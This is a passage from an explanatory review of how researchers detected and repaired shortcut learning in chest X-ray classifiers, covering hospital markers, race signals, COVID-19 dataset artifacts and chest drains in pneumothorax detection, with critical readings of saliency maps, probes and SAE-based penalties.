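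Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that saliency maps contain information people cannot see. Using images of simple shapes, they trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without one. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a saliency map which kind of network had produced it. On networks not used in its training, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square in the corner, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. For images of the affected class that did not contain the shortcut, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

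This shows that saliency maps can carry information about an absent shortcut, which the engineer's failure alone would not have suggested. But she can't use the method yet, because she has one network and no labels, while the classifier learned from the maps of 140 networks, labelled by whether they had a planted shortcut, as half of them did. Toy shapes are also much simpler than X-rays.

She may do better to look at a whole class of images at once. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a chest X-ray classifier, designed to be interpretable, that provides a summary picture of what it associates with each finding. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to CheXpert images of patients with enlarged hearts and trained the classifier on them. The text was legible in the summary picture for an enlarged heart. It also appeared faintly in the picture for edema (fluid in the lungs), which they had not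 tagged but which often accompanies an enlarged heart.

The researchers knew what they had planted, but someone who didn't would have had a fair chance of noticing a room code in a picture that should show a heart. A background blur would be much harder to spot. When the researchers retrained the classifier with guidance to avoid the text, the text disappeared from the summary picture. An auditor could confirm that the classifier no longer relied on the text by pasting it onto clean X-rays and counting how many answers changed.

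## Classifiers that recognised the hospital or the patient's race

In the tests with planted shortcuts, the researchers knew in advance what the shortcut was. Three chest X-ray studies published between 2018 and 2022 examined cues that nobody had planted, in convolutional networks built much like the diagnostic models of the time. Those networks are now outdated, but the studies are still worth reading because each records what first made the researchers suspicious and what the heat maps and other explanations then contributed.

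### Pneumonia at two hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and X-rays there were labelled as pneumonia whenever the report mentioned it as a possibility.

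The researchers trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, and kept the Indiana data for external validation. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

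The network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined patients and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. But it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either hospital it was trained on. The combined score was higher because it included comparisons between patients from different hospitals. If most diseased patients come from one hospital and most healthy ones from the other, a network can rank most pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital.

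After outside review, Zech and colleagues added a trivial model that ignored the image and ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate. It scored 0.861. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. The pooled test set had 8,388 X-rays from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH, so at the overall pneumonia rates about 92% of the positive X-rays came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the negative ones from NIH. For a score with only two values, the AUROC is the average of those two shares:

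$$\frac{0.92+0.80}{2}=0.86$$

Splitting the ordinary test set by hospital would have shown that the 0.931 was inflated, without data from a third hospital or a heat map.

The researchers trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. They then used activation maps, a method closely related to Grad-CAM, to see which regions indicated the hospital. The method divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and calculates, from each cell alone, the probability that the X-ray came from NIH. In 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells each gave a probability of at least 95%. The corners contributed most, and on individual images the map highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right.

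So many other cells also pointed to NIH that the researchers had to adjust the map to make the token stand out. They subtracted the scores for the other hospitals and the average over the image. Someone who saw only the adjusted map might paint over the token and think the problem was solved, but the classifier could still identify the hospital from most of the image.

The maps also explained a network trained to identify hospitals, rather than the pneumonia classifier that an audit would need to examine. That network's success proves that the pixels contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia classifier used it. Zech and colleagues settled that question with an experiment on the training data. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals, and trained a network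 on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on those two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the two training hospitals, but it did no better on Indiana. When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the gap between the network's performance there and on Indiana nearly disappeared. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences among its five scores could be partly chance, but the gap was statistically significant in all four groups with unequal rates.

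A hospital that trains a model only on its own patients can have the same problem. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with no errors in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they examined the images by hand.

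### COVID-19 and generated X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. Many of these networks were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They also built a seemingly better dataset from two collections from the same region of Spain.

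Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish one. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset also did well on new images from it and poorly on the first. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers began looking for specific shortcuts only after seeing these drops.

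They first tested some less worrying explanations for the gap. Simpler networks, which might have less capacity to memorise irrelevant details, generalised no better. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so it was unlikely that the Spanish test was harder just because some infected patients had normal-looking lungs.

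They made saliency maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that compares the image with many real X-rays instead of one blank image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left–right markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use these other features to look for COVID-19, but the two sources differed in their markers and in how technicians had positioned the patients.

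Since saliency maps show only location, DeGrave and colleagues also generated counterfactual images, edited X-rays that show how an image would have to change to belong to the other class. They used CycleGAN, which trains two image-editing networks together. The editor $G$ turns a negative X-ray $x$ into a positive-looking one, and $F$ turns a positive X-ray $y$ into a negative-looking one. Two further networks try to tell the edited images from real ones, and the editors learn to fool them. An additional loss keeps the edits reversible:

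$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc}=\mathbb{E}\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how far negative X-rays end up from the originals, on average, after being edited into the other class and back. The second does the same for positive X-rays. An editor that replaced the patient with somebody else would do worse on this measure than one that changed only what distinguishes the two classes. If positive X-rays all had a marker in a particular style, $G$ would learn to add a marker in that style.

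The editors changed the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect. They also added or removed markers and annotations and altered the brightness of the image borders, another sign of differences in positioning. The generated images confirmed some of the suspicions raised by the saliency maps and showed in more detail what differed.

The edited X-rays have a weakness as explanations of the classifier, though, because CycleGAN doesn't use the classifier to make them. It learns the differences between two collections of images, including some the classifier may ignore. DeGrave and colleagues ran the edited X-rays through the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. The classifiers were therefore responding to something in the edits, but this test couldn't show whether it was the lungs or the marker.

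The researchers tested that by editing X-rays. When they swapped the markers of one positive and one negative X-ray, the classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative X-ray (13.85 on the log scale) and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds by more than the marker had, and none lowered them by more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive X-rays, raised the odds by a factor of about 700. These figures come from individual X-rays, so they show that a marker can affect the classifier's output, but not how often it determines the answer.

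DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of disease. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) overstated this when it announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and said the models had ignored clinically significant indicators, since the maps did sometimes highlight the lungs.

They put it below half because some of the surviving performance could come from shortcuts. Both datasets contained the difference in positioning, so a network that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy when moved from one to the other. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had never seen. If these features correlate with the diagnosis at both hospitals, a network that uses them will score higher in external validation.

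The researchers also found such differences without a network, by averaging all the X-rays in each collection. The characteristic markers and borders were visible in the averages. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* took a similar approach, using networks that were each designed to detect one type of shortcut. If such a network can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

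### Race without a location

Work on race began by comparing error rates between groups of patients. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) that classifiers wrongly labelled patients from underserved groups as healthy more often than other patients. The classifiers' only input was the X-rays, and radiologists generally believed that X-rays did not show a patient's race.

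Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On three large chest X-ray collections, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was between 0.980 and 0.992, and between 0.955 and 0.983 when the researchers tested each network on the other two collections. It was 0.96 on chest CT scans (0.87 and 0.90 at other hospitals), 0.91 on neck X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms. External validation did not reveal a problem because the signal was also present in the external data.

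The obvious explanations fit the results poorly. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and disease labels reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks might have relied on bone density, which differs on average between groups, but one still scored 0.96 after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the image to obscure those differences.

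Five radiologists examined Grad-CAM maps of the race classifiers, and the researchers called the maps "non-contributory" because no region stood out consistently. When the researchers covered the highlighted regions, the AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, describes further attempts to locate the signal. The researchers divided the X-rays into nine squares and trained networks with one square missing. Whichever square they removed, the AUROC for White patients was 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square, it was 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row and between 0.60 and 0.75 for those in the bottom row.

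They also tested whether the signal was in coarse or fine detail. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad variations in brightness to fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps the broad patterns, which blurs the image, while a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones and leaves something like faint outlines. Performance stayed high under the low-pass filter until the images were visibly degraded, and under the high-pass filter even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

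Other filters kept or removed a single band of patterns, measured by distance from the centre of the transformed image.

| What remained of the image | AUROC, White patients |
|---|---|
| Only a coarse band (10–25) | 0.86 |
| Only an intermediate band (50–75) | 0.87 |
| Only a fine band (125–150) | 0.75 |
| Everything except 10–150 | 0.82 |

The signal also did not depend on high resolution. The AUROC was above 0.95 for images of 160 × 160 pixels and still 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 × 4 pixels.

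These experiments show less about the original network than they seem to. The researchers trained a new network for each filter and each missing square, so the results show where information about race is available, but not which of that information a network uses when it has the whole image. Covering the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM tested the original network, but it created X-rays with large blank rectangles unlike anything in the training data.

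Other studies found a weaker signal. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work on 1,296 patients in which the AUROC for race was only 0.66. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of age and sex from heart ultrasound videos carried over to another institution, but predictions of race did not. It attributed the race predictions to other characteristics that differ between groups.

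The mechanism might also have little to do with anatomy. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the signal lies in how often each shade of grey occurs, regardless of where. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, then found that the settings used to take and process the images explain part of the signal. This evidence came from testing how the models behaved under different settings, not from a heat map. Allowing for these settings also reduced the underdiagnosis bias, so the partial explanation was useful in practice. A difference in settings affects the whole image, which is consistent with the maps and filters failing to locate the signal.

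### Whether disease classifiers use race

A network trained to predict race will learn features that indicate race, but it matters more to patients whether a disease classifier does too. In the preprint, a linear probe on a disease classifier identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.86. In the published version, Gichoya and colleagues wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes by race.

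Glocker, Jones and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) that a probe cannot establish this. (The activation plots described earlier came from the paper's 2021 preprint.) As a toy example, suppose a network summarises each patient in two numbers and adds them to get the disease score, and race happens to be readable from their difference. Patients with (3, 1) and (1, 3) both get a disease score of 4, but a probe can tell them apart perfectly.

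With CheXpert images, the researchers trained race probes on four networks, two of which had never seen an X-ray in training.

| Network that supplied the activations | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease classifier, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease classifier, trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained only on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
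| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs can't have learned to use race as a shortcut for diagnosing disease, but a probe predicted race from its activations as accurately as from those of the disease classifiers. A high probe score is therefore very weak evidence that a classifier has learned such a shortcut.

Glocker and colleagues then re-examined the error rates, using one threshold for all patients, at which the classifier would wrongly label 20% of patients with some abnormality as "no finding". Among Black patients, the rate was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR, another large public collection. But the racial groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was. When they resampled the test patients to even out these differences, the rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%.

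Even on the resampled CheXpert data, the classifier caught 72% of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients, compared with 78% in White patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the classifiers used race, but they warned that their plots might not show weak associations, and some statistical tests suggested a link. Resampling also can't correct wrong labels. If doctors had missed a disease more often in one group, a classifier that repeated their mistakes would be scored as correct. The researchers concluded that no method of inspecting a model can replace well-designed validation studies.

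Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing models that encode an attribute to different degrees. In 2023, *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposed measuring whether unfairness rises with the strength of the encoding. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* extended the work on encoding to eye and skin images, and linked stronger encoding to larger gaps between groups. Such a correlation is better evidence than a single probe, although something else about the models could produce both the stronger encoding and the larger gaps.

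The same questions apply to current models. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), a linear probe on a foundation model's activations identified sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays better than three experienced radiologists did. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measure encoding and use separately. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes the differences between groups to the use of one decision threshold for all patients. This agrees with Glocker and colleagues, who found similar AUROCs across groups but different error rates at a single threshold. If that is right, the quickest way to find the problem is to count errors by group at the threshold the hospital will use.

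### Finding a fault and naming it

Performance tests first revealed these faults, so a sceptic could say that the explanations merely illustrated them. The pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers performed worse at new hospitals, and error rates by subgroup prompted the work on race.

But external validation doesn't identify the cause of a drop in performance. The cause could be sicker patients, different labels or a marker in the corner of the image, and each calls for a different response. External validation also needs enough cases to distinguish a drop from chance. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network, trained only at Mount Sinai, scored 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana, but with 39 cases the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). It can also miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals, as the position of the shoulders did for COVID-19.

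For this last reason, DeGrave and colleagues called explainable AI "a prerequisite to clinical deployment". Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because the maps and generated images only suggested what to test, and swapping the markers and moving the shoulders provided the proof. Averaging the images would have suggested some of the same candidates with almost no effort. Still, the maps gave developers a short list of cues to check, which the external score alone would not have done. This is the only one of the three cases in which explaining the diagnostic model itself clearly helped an auditor.

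Whether identifying a cue is enough to fix a model depends on how much of the image contains the cue. Developers can crop out a marker, but not signs of the hospital that appear across most of the image, or signs of race that a model can detect in almost any ninth of it. The repairs that worked in those cases relied on information about the data. Zech and colleagues equalised pneumonia rates between the hospitals, and Lotter accounted for the image settings. Both repairs identified the cue by a variable in the hospital's records, which a heat map cannot display. DeGrave and colleagues' recommendations also concern data: collecting positive and negative X-rays in the same way, and training networks to grade visible signs of disease instead of predicting a test result.

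Some recent tools address shortcuts before anyone trains a model. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* introduced AutoQC, free software that summarises a large X-ray collection and picks out images for a person to review. The shortcuts it addresses include text annotations and the patient's position.

Some cues come from ordinary medical care, and cleaner data won't remove them. Zech and colleagues pointed out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest drain used to treat it, so a classifier that relies on the drain could do well at every hospital and still miss patients nobody has treated yet.

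## A collapsed-lung classifier that detected the chest drain

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes part or all of the lung collapse. It can happen spontaneously, after an injury or as a complication of a medical procedure. *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025) describes its typical appearance on an X-ray as a black region along the edge of the lung with no visible blood vessels. In mild cases that region may be less than a centimetre wide.

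Doctors may watch and wait, operate, or insert a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out through the chest wall. The drain shows up on later X-rays as a long bright line, much easier to spot than the thin black strip of a pneumothorax. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, studied 3,062 X-rays of patients lying down at a Munich hospital. Of the patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 74.9% had a drain, compared with 12.7% of those with no pneumothorax.

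A rule based only on whether a patient has a chest drain would catch 74.9% of the collapsed-lung cases and correctly clear 87.3% of the healthy ones. Its AUROC would be 0.81, the average of those two rates. Established classifiers trained only on public collections reached no more than 0.778 on the same hospital's X-rays.

But the patients who need the software don't have a drain, because no doctor has found their pneumothorax yet. In Munich, X-rays showing a pneumothorax waited an average of 90 minutes for a radiologist's report, and AI could shorten that wait by moving suspicious X-rays up the queue. A classifier that detects drains would instead move treated patients ahead of untreated ones.

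### What the missed cases had in common

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) reported the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, using a reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known convolutional network trained on the NIH collection. They found it without a heat map, when a radiologist looked through the network's false alarms and misses and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then labelled the test cases by whether they showed a drain, and measured an AUROC of 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUROC was 0.87, close to the published figure, and did not reveal the difference.

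In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained on CheXpert. Two data science students with no medical background labelled the drains. The table also includes an intermediate prototype that Rueckel and colleagues tested in Munich.

| Study | Test images | AUROC, pneumothorax with drain | AUROC, pneumothorax without drain |
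|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | NIH | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Rueckel and colleagues | Munich | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The two middle rows show how external validation can miss this shortcut. The network's AUROC was 0.81 on CheXpert, where half of the pneumothoraces had a chest drain, and the same on NIH images when every pneumothorax had one. An auditor who tested it on those NIH images would have concluded that it worked equally well at a new hospital, although its AUROC for untreated patients there was 0.66.

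In Munich, the share of patients with a drain was about the same for small, medium and large pneumothoraces (75%, 78% and 72%). The gap between drained and undrained cases is therefore unlikely to arise because doctors drain mostly large pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. Rueckel and colleagues also compared patients who had an untreated pneumothorax with patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. The intermediate prototype could not tell these groups apart. Its AUROC rose to as much as 0.856 when the pneumothorax patients had drains and the others did not.

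All of this is ordinary error counting, done separately for images with and without a chest drain. The idea came from a radiologist who looked at the classifier's mistakes and knew that drains are used to treat collapsed lungs.

### Grouping X-rays by the network's activations

An auditor without such a radiologist could look for the groups by clustering the network's activations. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this after they already knew about the drains. They used a standard algorithm to group all the pneumothorax cases in the test set by the similarity of their activations just before the output. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of patients had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. The same method found no meaningful groups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

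Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *Slicing Through Bias*. They added a small layer that condenses the activations into 128 numbers while preserving what matters for the prediction, and clustered diseased and healthy patients separately. They then ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy). A pneumothorax that the network scores at 0.2 contributes $(0.2-1)^2=0.64$, and one that it scores at 0.9 contributes 0.01. People then look at the best and worst clusters and try to identify how they differ.

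The method found the drains again, and it also offered an explanation for why classifiers in earlier studies had performed differently for men and women even when trained on equal numbers of both. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. When Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of drains between the sexes in the test set, the difference in AUROC was no longer statistically significant. That doesn't prove the difference was zero, but it suggests that drains were a cause, which counting errors by sex alone would not reveal.

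The researchers also found a cue that nobody had reported. For atelectasis, a partly airless lung, the best and worst clusters seemed to differ in whether heart-monitoring cables were visible. The researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled 100 images from each cluster. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of images in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. A classifier that treats cables as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not test this by editing the cables out of any X-rays.

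In this case, analysing the model's activations clearly helped an auditor. A performance test could have exposed the problem with the cables only if someone had labelled them, and nobody had a reason to. The researchers used the activations to find the few hundred images they needed to look at, though the activations didn't explain anything by themselves.

### Probing layer by layer

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) examines the depth at which a shortcut appears in a network. Early layers tend to pick up easy patterns and later layers harder ones, so the paper measures each image's prediction depth, which is the earliest layer from which a simple classifier on the activations keeps giving the same answer. If many images have an unusually low prediction depth, the network may have learned a cue that is easier to detect than the disease.

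The researchers demonstrated this with pairs of small pictures, one above the other, where either picture alone gave away the answer. When the upper picture was a handwritten digit and the lower one a garment, the network relied on the digit, which is easier to classify. With the digit blanked out, accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. When the upper picture was a plane or a car, which is harder to classify than a garment, blanking it out left accuracy at 99%. A shortcut in the data therefore does harm only if the network finds it easier than the real signs. Accuracy on ordinary test images was at least 99% in both cases, so it would not have revealed the difference.

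*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) looked for the drain's effect in a more recent model. MedCLIP's image encoder is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 16 blocks of layers. The researchers froze the encoder and attached 17 linear probes, one after each block and one at the end. They trained the probes on NIH images to predict pneumothorax, not drains. They then compared the probes' confidence, meaning how far the predicted probability is from 0.5, for patients with and without a drain.

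In the first 13 blocks, confidence was low and similar in all groups. After that it rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier experiments on artificial shortcuts, in which noise spread over the whole image affected early layers and a small red square affected later ones.

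The curves are weak evidence that the drain causes the rise. Confidence also rose at block 13 when the researchers trained probes to detect enlarged hearts in a Spanish collection, where they saw no sign of a shortcut. Block 13 may be the depth at which this encoder's activations become useful for diagnosis. The measure also ignores whether a score is above or below 0.5, so a healthy patient scored at 0.7 and one scored at 0.3 both have a confidence of 0.2. The researchers didn't switch off any blocks or edit the drain out of any images, so the curves show what a probe can detect at each depth, not what MedCLIP's own predictions depend on.

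The final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than in 2019, when the figures were 0.94 and 0.77. The two pairs of figures probably measure different things, so the smaller gap may not mean that the newer model relies less on the drain. If Pedersen and colleagues had compared both groups of pneumothorax patients with the same healthy patients, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the two, about 0.830. They report 0.839, so they seem to have compared pneumothorax patients who had drains only with other patients who had drains, and done the same for patients without drains.

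Comparing the AUROC among patients with a drain to the AUROC among patients without one can hide the shortcut completely. A classifier that only detects drains would give every patient within each group the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5 in both groups and the gap would be zero. An auditor has to compare scores across the groups to expose the shortcut, as Rueckel and colleagues did.

The drain labels are a problem too. People labelled drains in the pneumothorax cases, but a network labelled them in all the other images. It assigned a drain to 10,494 of the 22,931 test images without a pneumothorax, or 46%, which is hard to believe when the Munich figure was 12.7%. When Pedersen and colleagues checked five images it had labelled as having no drain, they found drains in three.

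Even human labels give different figures for the share of pneumothoraces with a drain in the NIH test set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put it at 80%, while the labels that Pedersen and colleagues used give 63%. Those labels come from *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023), which reports agreement with experts ranging from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Labelling errors of this size make small differences between models hard to interpret, but they don't cast doubt on the shortcut itself, which several teams found with different labels.

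### Removing the shortcut through SAE features

All of this work is about finding the shortcut. In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to remove it using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a list of features. Their paper, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describes a general method, and pneumothorax is one of several test cases.

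The training set contained 576 CheXpert patients who had both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 who had neither, so detecting the drain fit the labels as well as detecting the collapsed lung. The researchers froze the RAD-DINO encoder and trained only a linear output layer on its 768-number embedding. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Ordinary training produced a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. The same output layer trained on data balanced across the four groups reached 56.0%.

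The repair had four steps:

1. The researchers trained an SAE with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's activations, with 64 features active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated training images with a pneumothorax from those without.
2. For each of the 120, a language model (Claude Opus 5.5) looked at the five training X-rays that activated the feature most, with the active area highlighted. It described the feature and gave it a score from 0 to 10 for how spurious it was. The researchers kept features with a score of at least 8.
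3. They ranked a separate pool of 600 X-rays by how strongly the kept features responded. Within each diagnosis, they subtracted the average embedding of the bottom 40% from that of the top 40%. The result is a direction $v$ in the embedding that should represent the drain or other shortcuts.
4. They trained the output layer again with a penalty for relying on that direction.

For a linear output layer with weights $w$, the simplest version of the penalty adds one term to the usual training loss $\mathcal{R}$:

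$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{R}+\lambda\,(w\cdot v)^2$$

A toy example shows how this penalty can help when the training data can't distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, the first for signs of a collapsed lung and the second for a drain, and the classifier reports pneumothorax when their weighted sum is above 2. Every training patient has both, (1, 1), or neither, (0, 0). Weights of (1, 3) and (4, 0) both give these patients scores of 4 and 0, so they fit the training data equally well. But with weights of (1, 3), an untreated pneumothorax at (1, 0) scores 1 and is missed, while a healthy patient with a drain at (0, 1) scores 3 and is wrongly flagged. The drain direction is $v$ = (0, 1), so the penalty is 9λ for the first set of weights and zero for the second. The second set therefore has the lower training loss, and it classifies all four kinds of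 patient correctly.

The repairs worked better when the researchers penalised eight directions instead of one, perhaps because drains enter from different sides and at different angles, or because the features included other shortcuts. With eight directions, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the 56.0% achieved by balanced training.

### How far the result goes

With only 25 patients in each test group, one patient is worth 4 percentage points. The standard error of an accuracy of 56% is

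$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56\times0.44}{25}}\approx0.10$$

or about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 75%. Each result is the average of three training runs, but this hardly helps, because all three runs use the same test patients. The improvement from 33.3% to 56.0% amounts to between five and six patients. It is probably real, since it agrees with everything else known about this shortcut, but a test this small can't show that one repair is better than another or that any of them beats balanced training.

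The target is also low: 56.0% accuracy in the worst group is not usable, since a coin flip would be right for about half the patients in every group. Worst-group accuracy is a somewhat too harsh measure here, because the lowest of four noisy numbers tends to fall below the true value. In a test of this size, a classifier that was right 65% of the time in every group would show a worst group of about 55% on average. Even so, matching balanced training means the repair removed much of the harm done by the confounded data, without necessarily making the classifier good at finding collapsed lungs.

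Fel and colleagues write that they used no drain annotation to build the direction from the language model's scores. The scoring itself didn't use drain labels, but they were used at two other points. The researchers chose every setting, including the penalty strength and the number of directions, by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients grouped by drain. The pool of 600 X-rays was also already balanced, with 150 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain.

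The pool supplied 300 counterexamples that the original training data lacked. In that data, every pneumothorax patient has a drain and no other patient does, so ranking the patients within one diagnosis could not have separated those with drains from those without. An auditor who had never thought of drains could not assemble such a pool. She could collect X-rays at random, but if 12.7% of patients without a pneumothorax had a drain, as in Munich, only 32% of the top group would have drains, even with a perfect ranking. The difference between the averages would then reflect the drain much less clearly.

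Fel and colleagues ran the scoring twice, with different prompts, which the paper prints in an appendix. The first prompt told the language model that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a chest drain, and it led to 24 features. The second led to 38 features, including 18 of those 24. It never mentioned drains and asked for anything that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax, but its first example was "medical devices or hardware", and a chest drain is the obvious device to look for in these patients.

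Still, the second prompt produced a list close to what an auditor would want. The language model picked out chest drains, though the prompt didn't mention them, along with heart-monitoring leads, text burned into the image and black strips at the border. The eight directions built from its choices contained almost all of the drain direction that the researchers had calculated from labelled images (0.983, where 1 is complete coverage). Eight random directions in a 768-number embedding would cover only about 0.1. So the features contained the shortcut, and a language model could recognise it from pictures. An auditor could use the list on its own, by labelling a few hundred images for each suspicious feature and counting errors.

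More generally, penalising an internal signal during training can make that signal harder to monitor afterwards.

### Repairs that need no interpretability

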